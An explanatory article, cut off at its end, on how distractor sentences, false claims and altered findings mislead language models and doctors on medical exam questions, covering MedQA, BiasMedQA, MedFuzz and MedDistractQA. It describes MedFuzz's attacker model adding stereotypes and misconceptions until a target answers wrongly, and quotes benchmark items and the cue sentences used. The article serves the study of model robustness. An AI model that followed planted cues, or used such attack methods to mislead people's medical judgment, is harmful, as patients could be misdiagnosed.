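# How misleading cues trap language models in medical question answering

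## What a misleading cue is and how medical question answering is tested

Medical question answering is the task of answering written questions about medicine, most often about a patient described in the question. Researchers use it to measure the medical knowledge of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The questions usually come from exams that doctors sit, and on the best-known set the strongest models now score above human experts. The same models can still answer incorrectly when a case contains a misleading cue, which is a detail or claim that points towards a wrong answer. The cue can be a remark about a neighbour's illness, a patient's mistaken theory, or a set of familiar symptoms that a single test result contradicts.

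### How an exam question works

Most of these questions open with a vignette, a short written patient case. The *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021) describes the format that the National Board of Medical Examiners teaches to people who write US medical exams. The question itself, called the lead-in, follows the vignette and precedes a list of options, one correct and three to seven wrong. In the guide's sample question, a 32-year-old man has had spreading weakness for four days and has lost his reflexes, ten days after a respiratory infection. The lead-in is "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" and the answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often follows an infection. The wrong options include poliomyelitis and myasthenia gravis.

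The wrong options in a medical question can all be diagnoses that experts would consider somewhat likely, but less likely than the right one. A misleading cue then only has to make the second most likely diagnosis seem more likely than the right one.

Exam writers try to keep such cues out. The NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, tells its question writers in the *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020) to "exclude irrelevant information that may mislead the examinee", and Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) lists irrelevant details in the vignette as a common pitfall. The advice helps make exams fair, but it also means that most details in a vignette are there for a reason, so a candidate who treats each one as a hint will usually do well. Patients in a clinic, by contrast, mention relatives, pets and things they have read, and the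 doctor has to work out which details matter.

### MedQA and its ceiling

The standard collection of these questions is MedQA. For *What Disease does this Patient Have*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) gathered 12,723 English questions from real and mock US licensing exams that were free to read online. They deleted one wrong option at random from each question to leave four options, and set aside 1,273 questions for testing. Of 100 questions they sampled, 98 described a patient. The best system they tried got 36.7% right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

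Their first example, a MedQA question, shows that exam questions do contain irrelevant details. A young man has pain on urinating after unprotected sex, and the answer is a chlamydia infection. The vignette also mentions that his mother has rheumatoid arthritis, which has no bearing on the answer, and one of the wrong options is lupus, another autoimmune disease. But nobody planted that detail as a test, and MedQA has no version of the question without it, so we couldn't tell whether the mention of arthritis had caused a wrong answer.

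Scores have since risen close to 100%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) puts the pass mark at 60% and human expert performance at 87%. OpenAI's Codex barely passed with 60.2% in 2022, and the company's GPT-4 reached 86.1% a year later. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues ran the full test set again for *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 questions correctly (96.86%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 1,232 (96.78%).

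A difference of one question out of 1,273 is no basis for preferring either model, because each score has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Eleven of the fifteen text-generating set-ups that Freyer and colleagues tried scored between 94% and 97%, including Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The last leaderboard in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), which uses the company's own sample of 2,000 questions, still has o1, released by OpenAI in 2024, in first place at 96.52%. Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models because the scores have clustered near the top.

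Some of the remaining misses may be due to flawed official answers. Across four medical question sets, Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions that all twelve of their main models got wrong, including twelve from MedQA. They then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the official answers, and it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. This is a model's judgment, not a clinician's, but it suggests that 100% accuracy may not be a meaningful target.

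Models may answer some MedQA questions correctly because they saw them in training, as the dataset has been public since 2020. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the hidden question. The most successful model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions in MedQA and two similar sets. Models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. But most of their correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct, so memory seems to be a modest help, not the main source of their scores.

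The printed options seem to help much more. Billings and colleagues advise question writers that a good candidate should usually be able to answer with the options covered. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop probably comes from questions that can't be answered without their options. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) discarded such questions, which made up more than a quarter of MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams, but only 14 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA. They also found that some models pick the right option more than half the time with the question hidden, which is twice the rate of guessing.

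Two models can therefore both score 96% on the original MedQA even if one works from the patient's findings and the other relies on how the answer options look. To tell them apart, researchers alter the case and compare each model's answers before and after the change.

### Three ways to alter a case

The following case is invented.

> A 58-year-old man wakes with a hot, swollen, painful right knee. He drinks beer most evenings and takes a diuretic for high blood pressure. Fluid from the joint contains no bacteria. Under polarised light it shows needle-shaped, negatively birefringent crystals. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
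>
> (A) Gout (B) Pseudogout (C) Septic arthritis (D) Rheumatoid arthritis

The answer is gout. Birefringence describes how a crystal behaves under polarised light, and needle-shaped crystals with negative birefringence are the urate crystals that cause gout. Pseudogout can look the same from outside the joint, but its crystals contain calcium, tend to be rhomboid and show positive birefringence. The beer and the diuretic are circumstantial evidence for gout, since both can raise uric acid in the blood, but the crystals confirm the diagnosis.

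Suppose a researcher adds the sentence "His neighbour's dog has rheumatoid arthritis" to a medical question. This is a distractor sentence. It has no clinical relevance and doesn't change the right answer, but it brings a wrong option to mind. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added such sentences to MedQA questions in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*. Vals AI ran a related test in which GPT-4o wrote racial stereotypes into MedQA questions, such as a remark that a Black patient seemed hostile, again without changing the right answer.

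The general forerunner of these tests is GSM-IC, introduced in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It adds one irrelevant sentence, such as a line about somebody's shoe size, to school arithmetic problems. Of the problems that models of the GPT-3.5 generation solved without the extra sentence, at most 18% stayed solved whichever sentence the researchers added. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still found a significant effect with a successor test.

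The researcher could instead replace the remark about the dog with a false claim that supports a wrong option, such as "The patient has read that needle-shaped crystals are a sign of pseudogout." The remark about the dog is a distractor that may well be true, and the model only has to see that it is irrelevant. The claim about the crystals is relevant, so the model has to recognise that it is false. A patient's hunch is also easier to dismiss than the same claim attributed to a medical guideline, so researchers can vary the supposed source as well. The correct answer is still gout whatever the source, because the crystals are still needle-shaped.

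In the last alteration, the researcher replaces the needle-shaped crystals with "rhomboid, positively birefringent crystals" and leaves every other word unchanged. The man still drinks beer, takes his diuretic and has a hot knee, but the right answer is now pseudogout. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases built this way, each made up of an original, called the control case, and an edited version, called the trap case. The test is named after the Einstellung effect, the psychologists' term for persisting with a familiar solution when the problem calls for another. The misleading cue here is the ordinary, truthful background already in the case, which still suggests gout after the deciding finding has changed.

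### Holding an answer and changing it

A model that solves the original question must keep its answer when a distractor sentence or a false claim is added, but change it when a finding is replaced so that a different answer becomes right. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. The table compares the right answers for the knee case with the answers of two imaginary models, both of which solve the original.

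| | Original case | Remark about the dog added | False claim about crystals added | Crystals replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Gout | Gout | Gout | Pseudogout |
| Model that ignores every alteration | Gout | Gout | Gout | Gout (wrong) |
| Model that follows every alteration | Gout | Rheumatoid arthritis (wrong) | Pseudogout (wrong) | Pseudogout |

A model that ignores every change to a question appears steady when researchers add only irrelevant or false material, but it would also miss a laboratory result that should change the diagnosis, such as a new finding of crystals. A model that follows every change would catch that result but also accept false information. A good score on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on the other. A remedy that teaches a model to disregard late or surprising details could likewise improve its results with distractor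 sentences while making it worse at noticing a finding that matters.

"Holding" and "changing" are shorthand for the researcher's comparison of the model's answers to different versions of a case. The model diagnoses each version separately, so it is not revising an earlier opinion. Only the researcher, who sees both answers, can judge whether the difference between them was justified.

Many studies outside the exam format test only whether a model holds its answer when it should. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis* (2026) examines rewordings that preserve the meaning of a case and finds that models often change their answers. In such studies, the new wording may also have altered the medicine, in which case a new answer could be reasonable. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage advice (whether a patient can manage at home, should see a clinician or needs a test),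 addresses this problem by comparing models with doctors. It reanalyses the cases where the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewording. On these cases, the physicians' performance shifted by only 0.8 percentage points on average, while the models' performance still dropped substantially. This does not prove that each rewording was medically neutral, but it does show that models changed their recommendations where doctors, as a group, did not.

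Replaced findings need the opposite guarantee, that the correct answer has changed. This is easy in the knee case, because the crystals outweigh everything else, but many findings are less decisive. If a new symptom made pseudogout only slightly more likely than before, a model that still answered gout might be reasoning quite well, and marking it wrong would be a flaw in the test. How far results from paired cases can be trusted depends heavily on how carefully someone has checked that the answer changed.

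Paired cases also need a score that counts both answers. Baseline accuracy is the share of original or control cases that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gets both the control case and the trap case right, so it can never be higher than baseline accuracy. If a model solves 90 of 100 control cases, and for 50 of those it also solves the matching trap case, its baseline accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. The 40-point difference is the share of pairs in which the model diagnosed the control case correctly but failed when the deciding finding was different, either by repeating the old diagnosis or by making another mistake.

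A model that ignores every alteration would have a robust accuracy of zero, however well it did on the control cases. A gullible model, which follows every alteration, would do very well because following the alteration is correct in paired cases. Robust accuracy on paired cases therefore can't detect gullibility, which only distractor sentences and false claims can reveal.

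## From doctors' diagnostic errors to the first biased exam questions, up to 2024

People also cling to familiar answers and follow misleading details, and psychologists studied both habits for decades before anyone tested a language model for them. In 1942, Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiments on the first habit, called the Einstellung effect, using puzzles about imaginary water jars. In one puzzle, the task is to measure exactly 100 units with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the second jar, then use it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

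Luchins had people solve several puzzles in a row that all work this way. Then he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method still works, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is much quicker. People who had skipped the practice puzzles usually saw this, while most of those who had done them kept using the long method. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, and the solution is 28 − 3. Many of the people who had practised could not solve this puzzle.

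The last puzzle resembles the trap cases in *MedEinst*, where the case looks familiar but the usual answer no longer fits. Luchins knew where his participants' habit came from because he had created it a few minutes earlier. A language model, however, normally answers each exam case with no memory of the others, so any such habit probably comes from its training, which outside researchers can rarely inspect.

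### Distracting findings in doctors' cases

A 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in the upper abdomen. He has drunk heavily for years, his liver has an irregular surface and his ankles are swollen. The diagnosis is cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. He also had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago and has had no recent checks for its return.

The cancer is a distracting finding, a fact about the patient that calls a particular disease to mind but has nothing to do with his present illness. The case is from a set that researchers have used in several experiments. For *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), Silvia Mamede and colleagues gave twelve cases, six simple and six complex, to 72 residents (doctors training in a specialty) in Rotterdam. Each case had three versions, with a distracting finding at the beginning, at the end, or not at all. Each resident diagnosed all twelve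 cases once, four in each version.

On the complex cases, the residents got 43% right without a distracting finding, 36% when the finding came at the end, and 18% when it came at the beginning. The drop to 36% was not statistically significant. The position of the finding therefore mattered a great deal, even though the residents had the same facts either way.

One explanation is premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis early and giving the rest of the case less attention. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, timed 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates as they read cases of this kind. Their accuracy was 27% without a distracting finding, 11% with an early one and 17% with a late one. They also read faster when the distracting finding came early, at 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49, but their reading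 speed did not change significantly when it came late.

When the distracting finding appeared early, students wrongly named the disease it suggests (or a related one) in 33% of cases, compared with 13% without the finding. They had been told to work as quickly as possible and that "the first impression is often correct", which may have made the effect larger.

A misleading cue can also come from outside the case. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede and colleagues had 36 residents judge the diagnoses of six patients and then diagnose eight new patients. Four of the new patients resembled earlier ones but had different diseases. Second-year residents averaged 1.55 correct out of 4 on these look-alikes and 2.19 on the other four cases. First-year residents did better on the look-alikes, averaging 2.03 against 1.42 on the others. Both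 groups improved when they went through the look-alike cases again in a structured way.

Even reading about a disease can lead doctors to misdiagnose cases that resemble it. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases, then diagnosed cases six hours later in what seemed to be an unrelated study. They correctly diagnosed 56% of the cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 70% of those that resembled the other.

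### A patient's wrong guess

The first test of this kind on language models used a much blunter cue. In *Language models are susceptible to incorrect patient self-diagnosis in medical applications*, Ziaei and Schmidgall (2023) added one sentence to each of 400 MedQA questions, "The patient is convinced that various medical sources suggest the correct answer is", followed by a wrong option picked at random. In their example, a man has used a decongestant nasal spray several times a day for weeks, and the question asks for a likely consequence. The right answer is persistent congestion, but the model chose permanent loss of smell when the added sentence named it.

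GPT-3.5 fell from 53% to 37%, Google's PaLM from 45% to 26%, and Meta's Llama 2 from 36% to 26%. GPT-4 went from 75% to 73%, a difference of about eight questions, which could easily be due to chance.

Doctors seem to find a patient's incorrect suggestion about the diagnosis fairly easy to set aside. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which 25 physicians watched recorded consultations with complications such as poor English or an atypical illness. Incorrect suggestions and emotional volatility were the two complications they were most likely to dismiss. So a model that adopts a patient's wrong guess is not obviously repeating a common human error.

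### BiasMedQA and its seven sentences

The following year, *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to seven sentences and all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set, creating BiasMedQA. Each sentence comes after the question, contains a wrong option, and is named after a bias known in doctors. The frequency bias sentence is "Most frequently, doctors diagnose this as ... based on past cases", with the wrong option in the gap. The false consensus bias sentence is "Most of your colleagues believe that ... is the correct answer."

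The self-diagnosis sentence is the one from 2023. In the other four, the model is told that it recently diagnosed a similar patient with the wrong option (recency), that it is initially confident in that option (confirmation), that its hospital has been using that option for ten years (status quo), or that the patient's culture commonly treats that option with herbal remedies (cultural). Not every sentence suits every question. The status quo sentence, for example, makes little sense when the option is a diagnosis rather than a drug.

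Every model lost accuracy with every sentence. On average across the six models, accuracy fell by 18.2 percentage points with the frequency sentence, 17.7 with the false consensus sentence, 8.1 with the confirmation sentence, and between 11.8 and 12.9 with the other four. These averages come from the paper's table of scores, which doesn't match its text. The text gives 24.9% for false consensus and describes it as the most damaging bias.

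With the frequency sentence added, Llama 2, one of the weaker models, got 10.4% of the questions right, about half the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options. Distraction alone would have moved its score towards 20%. To score well below that, it must have been favouring particular wrong options, most likely the one named in the added sentence.

GPT-4's baseline accuracy was 72.7%, although Schmidgall and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more elaborate prompting raised it to 90.2% on MedQA. One likely reason for the gap is that the models in BiasMedQA had to reply with only a single letter, so they could not work through the case in writing first. The results are best read as a historical record of quick answers from 2023 models.

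### The same questions in 2025

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) reran BiasMedQA on eight newer models as part of a wider study of bias. The table compares the 2024 scores with those of six of these models. Losses are in percentage points, and the average is across all seven sentences.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schmidgall and colleagues, 2024* | | | |
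| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 5.4 | 10.2 (false consensus) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.8% | 7.8 | 14.5 (frequency) |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 18.6 | 25.8 (false consensus) |
| PaLM 2 | 42.9% | 18.6 | 26.2 (frequency) |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.7% | 20.0 | 25.3 (frequency) |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 33.4% | 10.0 | 17.9 (false consensus) |
| *Mekky and colleagues, 2025* | | | |
| o4-mini | 92.5% | 1.9 | 3.4 (frequency) |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5% | 6.1 | 9.8 (status quo) |
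| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 4.3 | 5.3 (false consensus) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0% | 4.4 | 7.9 (frequency) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 77.5% | 14.4 | 25.1 (frequency) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 5.5 | 11.0 (frequency) |

OpenAI's o4-mini lost almost no accuracy. The claim that most colleagues favour a wrong answer lowered its score by 0.2 points, compared with more than 25 for GPT-3.5. o4-mini is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and this may well have helped. But it was the only reasoning model among the eight and also had the highest baseline accuracy, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

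DeepSeek V3 started with a higher baseline than the GPT-4 of 2024 but lost almost three times as much accuracy on average. GPT-4.1 lost slightly more than its predecessor, although differences in how the two studies posed the questions could explain that. Newer models were therefore not necessarily more resistant, and baseline accuracy was a poor predictor of how much a model would lose. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, lost only 5.9 points on average, but it started at 24% and had few correct answers to lose.

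### How far the sentences resemble human bias

Schmidgall and colleagues say they modelled their sentences on experiments in which doctors became less accurate, but the resemblance is loose. In the lawyer's case, the prostate cancer is part of the patient's history, and the doctor has to work out that it doesn't explain the liver problem. The false consensus sentence gives the model only the answer other people prefer, with no information about the patient.

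Following other people's judgment can be reasonable. A model that gets half of these questions right would do better to adopt the majority view of a group of doctors, if it really knew that view. The sentence reporting the doctors' view is false, but the model can check it only by solving the question. Some of the large losses among the weaker models may therefore reflect reasonable deference to doctors, and later studies have varied who makes the claim to see how much this matters. Deference is much harder to justify when a model would otherwise have answered correctly and had good reason to be confident.

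Other sentences describe a bias without producing it. Confirmation bias in people begins with an opinion they have already formed, but a model that reads "You are initially confident" has formed no opinion and has only been told that it did. Similarly, the Rotterdam residents had spent time on the earlier patients who later misled them, while the recency sentence only mentions such a patient.

The position of the cue differs too. All seven sentences come after the question, just before the options. In Mamede's complex cases, a distracting finding did a lot of harm when it came early but little when it came late. The usual explanation for the early effect is that the reader settles on an answer and skims the rest. That can't apply here, because the model has already read the whole case when it reaches the added sentence.

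BiasMedQA is a good test of whether a model will abandon a right answer when somebody suggests a wrong one, but it is weaker evidence that models share the biases its sentences are named after. Schmidgall and colleagues also used it to test warnings and worked examples as remedies.

### MedFuzz: a model that writes the misleading details

The seven sentences are the same for every question, apart from the wrong option. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) instead had one language model write misleading details to fit each case. The name comes from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it unexpected input until it fails.

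The method uses two models, an attacker and a target. The target first answers the original question, and the process continues only if the answer is right. The attacker, which is given the correct answer, then adds details about the patient, such as income, habits or country of origin. It is instructed to appeal to medical misconceptions and stereotypes without changing the correct answer. The target reads the new version without access to the old one, writes out its reasoning, and reports its confidence in each option. If its answer is still right, the attacker analyzes this output to find why the attempt failed and tries again. The process stops when the target gives a wrong answer or the attacker runs out of attempts.

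In the example that Ness and colleagues discuss most, a six-year-old boy has jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, and his blood contains elongated, curved cells. The correct answer is sickle cell disease. The attacker added that his family is poor, that he often visits the hospital for minor ailments, and that his parents use herbal remedies. It also added that the family has a history of thalassaemia, another inherited blood disorder, and that the parents are immigrants from a region where haemoglobin C is common. The target switched its answer to haemoglobin C.

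This is an imperfect example of a stereotype misleading a model. The family's use of herbal remedies is irrelevant, but the parents' region of origin is a clue to which haemoglobin variant a child might have inherited, and Ness and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the wrong option more likely. The question also refers to a picture of the boy's haemoglobin electrophoresis, a test that separates the variants, but the model received only the text. The curved cells still point to sickle cell disease, but without the picture the case is less clear-cut than its author intended.

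Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz*, a blog post about the same project, reports scores for seven models. GPT-4 started at 87.4%, fell to 74.4% after one attempt per question and stood at 62.2% after four. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet fell from 87.3% to 66.2%, and GPT-3.5 from 64.2% to 33.0%. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, lost less than either GPT-4 or Claude, falling from 73.1% to 54.4%. The post describes GPT-4 and Claude as still comparable with humans, but the human average it gives is 76.6%, on ordinary exams without misleading additions.

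MedFuzz scores can only go down, because the attacker skips questions that the target first got wrong, and one wrong answer in four attempts counts against the target. A model that was unsure of its original answer might get one of those attempts wrong whatever the attacker wrote. The scores are therefore a kind of worst case and are not directly comparable with the losses in BiasMedQA, where the model is given each sentence only once.

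Ness and colleagues devised a check for this problem in individual cases. For the boy with sickle cell disease, they generated 30 harmless versions of the added text with the same length and sentence structure. In one, the parents are researchers who believe in modern medicine, and the boy is well nourished. They measured how much each version changed the target model's probability of answering correctly. None changed it as much as the attack had, so the attack's content, and not just the extra words, seems to have mattered.

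They tested a handful of cases this way, and only this one gave a clear result. The next best had a 10% probability of arising by chance, and the others had higher probabilities. They had picked these cases as especially interesting from a ranked list of successful attacks, and doctors had reviewed only the top ten. It is therefore hard to know how many of GPT-4's lost points come from misleading content, how many from unstable answers, and how many from edits that made the wrong option medically reasonable.

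The target model's explanations were of limited help in understanding the successful attacks. In 10–20% of these attacks, its written reasoning mentioned none of the added details, and in most it left out at least one.

### Giving people and models the same cases

The most direct way to test whether models share doctors' biases is to give them the cases that misled doctors. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) did this with ChatGPT, using five earlier experiments with 265 residents. ChatGPT received the same instructions as the residents and, like them, had no options to choose from. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses for the residents and for ChatGPT running GPT-4. In two of the experiments, the cue was a description of the patient's disruptive behaviour, such as aggression or contempt.

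| Misleading cue | Residents without it | Residents with it | GPT-4 without it | GPT-4 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting finding, early | 54% | 39% | 58% | 25% |
| Distracting finding, late | 54% | 44% | 58% | 34% |
| Disruptive patient, first experiment | 64% | 54% | 67% | 50% |
| Disruptive patient, second experiment | 51% | 41% | 63% | 50% |
| Earlier look-alike patient | 55% | 39% | 75% | 75% |
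| Earlier Wikipedia entry | 70% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

The residents' scores for distracting findings are higher here than the ones above because they include the simple cases. With an early finding, GPT-4 lost 33 points and the residents lost 15. But the experiment has only twelve cases, and Schmidt and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4 and the residents, so it is safer to say only that the distracting findings misled both.

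Even some of these cases are open to objection. In one, the patient has stomach cancer, and the researchers added that he smokes, has long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers, and has a father who had a stomach ulcer. Some residents diagnosed an ulcer. Smoking and those painkillers raise the risk of an ulcer, so the added details are real evidence for the wrong answer. The cancer diagnosis comes from an actual patient, but the added history doesn't, and it is debatable how confident a good doctor should be after reading the altered version.

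GPT-4 and the residents differed most in how they responded to cues from outside the case. Earlier look-alike patients and the Wikipedia entry lowered the residents' scores but left GPT-4's unchanged. ChatGPT gave the same diagnoses even when Schmidt and colleagues asked it to keep the earlier patients in mind. But in BiasMedQA, one sentence about a similar recent patient lowered GPT-4's score by nearly five points. It seems that a sentence naming the wrong answer could mislead GPT-4 even when the experience that misleads doctors did not.

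The evidence for that contrast is thin, though. ChatGPT diagnosed only eight cases in the look-alike experiment and four in the Wikipedia one, so one different answer would have changed its score substantially. The residents' figures of 55% and 39% also match those of the second-year group in the 2010 experiment. Leaving out the first-year residents, who did better on the look-alikes, makes doctors in general seem more prone to the bias than that experiment found.

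*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger comparison, though with another kind of alteration. It gave 800 case texts, both original and altered, to four models and 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. For each text, the models and students answered yes or no to three questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in to be seen, and whether the patient needed a test or other resource.

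The alterations changed or removed the patient's gender, made the patient sound more hesitant or more excitable, or turned the case into a conversation with an AI doctor or a summary of one. None of them suggested a wrong answer. Gourabathina and colleagues report that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. Changes of format affected the students more. When the students read summaries, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often than with the original cases, while the models' recommendations stayed much the same on average.

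The first of these results depends on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one. If a model always answers no, its answers never change, but its mutual information is zero because there is no variation to predict. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test. The students gave a more even mix of answers and could score higher for that reason alone. Some of the models' apparent sensitivity to gender and style may therefore come from the measure.

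The changes in the students' answers are also hard to interpret. No student saw two versions of the same case, so the answers to a summary could differ because different students judged the case differently. The summaries may also have left out important details, in which case a changed recommendation could be right. Gourabathina and colleagues did not score answers as correct or incorrect, so their comparison shows that the models and students responded to different changes, but not which would have treated the patients better.

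## Irrelevant details added to exam questions, 2025–2026

If the text added to a case might be real evidence, a model's new answer may not be a mistake. This made the home region of the boy with sickle cell disease a doubtful addition. From 2025, researchers tried to avoid the problem by adding details unrelated to the patient's illness, such as a joke or a remark about somebody's pet.

### How MedDistractQA is built

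In April 2025, Vishwanath and colleagues introduced MedDistractQA, which adds one distractor sentence to each question in the MedQA test set. GPT-4o wrote each sentence around a medical term from one of the question's wrong options, so that the sentence would not give away the right answer. In the benchmark's Nonliteral version, the term has a non-medical meaning, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer." In the Bystander version, the health problem belongs to a person or animal other than the patient, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

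In one Nonliteral question, a six-year-old boy has had pain when urinating for two days, and his urine is cloudy and red. The task is to identify the features of the virus responsible. The most likely cause is adenovirus, which carries double-stranded DNA, but one wrong option describes a virus with single-stranded DNA. In the added sentence, the boy jokes that his favourite mystery novel has a plot "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA".

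GPT-4o chose the single-stranded option. Its reply called the joke a "hint" and then "a direct clue pointing towards option [A]", but also stated that parvovirus, the virus it was referring to, doesn't typically cause urinary infections. The reply therefore contained the medical information needed to reject this option, but the model gave more weight to the joke.

In a less absurd Bystander example, a drowsy man with slurred speech smells of alcohol, but his blood alcohol is too low to explain his condition, which suggests that he has taken a sedative such as a benzodiazepine. The added detail is that his aunt has a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o answered that the man had low blood sugar and cited the candy as support. The case gives no blood sugar reading, so a doctor would want to take one, but the friend's candy doesn't make low blood sugar any more likely.

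### Which models lost the most

Vishwanath and colleagues tested 29 models. Adding the Nonliteral sentences lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points, and adding the Bystander sentences lowered it by 1.3 to 17.9 points. Open models, which anyone can download, lost far more accuracy on average than proprietary ones.

| Type of model | Number tested | Average loss, Nonliteral | Average loss, Bystander |
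|---|---|---|---|
| Open, general | 18 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Open, medical | 3 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Proprietary | 8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The proprietary models were also better at the original questions, which may explain much of the gap. Across all the models, those with higher baseline accuracy had smaller losses, and baseline accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in these losses (r² = 0.578 for Nonliteral and 0.486 for Bystander).

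In the rerun of BiasMedQA, by contrast, a model's baseline accuracy poorly predicted how much accuracy it lost. The difference could be chance, since the rerun tested only eight models. But BiasMedQA's added sentences also claim that doctors or patients favour an answer, and how often a model follows such claims may depend less on its medical knowledge than on how its developers trained it.

Extra training on medical material made no significant difference to the losses, but the study included only three medical models and could easily have missed a modest effect. Two of them, Meerkat and UltraMedical, started from the same small Llama model. Meerkat lost significantly less than the original Llama, while UltraMedical lost slightly more, but not significantly.

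Reasoning also had mixed results. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both capable of extended reasoning, were among the most robust models. But small models trained to imitate a larger model's written reasoning had lower baseline accuracy and lost more accuracy when the Bystander sentences were added.

### Adding a paragraph from a textbook

Vishwanath and colleagues suspected that retrieval, which fetches passages from reference texts and adds them to a model's input, could distract models in a similar way. Developers often recommend retrieval to make medical answers more accurate. The researchers added the most similar paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, to each original MedQA question. Most models got worse, with changes ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9.

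A paragraph can resemble a question without helping to answer it. A paragraph on treating gout would closely match the question about the man with the swollen knee, but it might not cover how to tell gout crystals from pseudogout crystals. In a check on six models, adding the best-matching paragraph instead of a lower-ranked one made no significant difference, so similarity seems to have been a poor guide to usefulness. Harrison's also covers only internal medicine, while MedQA includes questions on surgery, psychiatry and children's diseases.

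The experiment is good evidence against adding one loosely matched paragraph to every question, but weaker evidence against retrieval in general, since a better system might find passages that contain the answer. It is also unclear whether the paragraphs did harm in the same way as the distractor sentences. Models harmed more by one tended to be harmed more by the other, but the r² was only 0.17 to 0.18.

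### Everyday details and small talk

Other researchers have added details unrelated to any wrong option, which helps show whether any interruption would do the same harm. For *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT's medical counsel* (2024), Safrai and Azaria collected small talk from online workers, such as a remark about biking to the park to watch the birds. They put one of these remarks after every sentence of 122 licensing exam questions and asked each question both with and without answer options.

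With the small talk added, GPT-3.5's overall score fell from 66.8% to 56.6%. Most of the drop came from questions without answer options, where its score fell from 61.5% to 44.3%. GPT-4 was unaffected, scoring 83.6% with options and 67.2% without. So even in 2024, a strong model could handle a lot of small talk, as long as none of it suggested an answer.

A later experiment by Amazon researchers also removed the answer options. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (2025), Cai, Wang and colleagues took 512 MedQA cases and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write ten everyday sentences about the patient's hobbies, job or home for each case. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, at 9.4 points. The two strongest of the nine models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, lost 1.5 and 2.1 points, and neither loss was statistically significant.

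Extra length did not cause the drop in accuracy. When Cai and colleagues replaced every character of the ten sentences with a blank space, Llama was as accurate as on the original cases. A single everyday sentence lowered its accuracy by about 3.5 points, roughly half the drop from a MedDistractQA sentence. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different question formats, but it fits the idea that sentences do more harm when they suggest a wrong option.

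Models can also read medical meaning into a detail about someone's kitchen. In one case, a man's kidneys fail two weeks after a heart catheterization because the procedure dislodged cholesterol crystals that block small arteries. One of the added sentences says that he recently had granite countertops installed. Llama concluded that he had a kidney crisis caused by scleroderma, reasoning that granite contains silica and that silica exposure is a risk factor for the disease. Breathing in silica dust is a risk factor, mainly for people who cut stone for a living, but choosing granite countertops doesn't count as exposure. The larger gpt-oss-120b mentioned the renovation in its reasoning, dismissed it as "Not relevant", and got the diagnosis right.

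### MEDQA-TD: keeping the most misleading sentence

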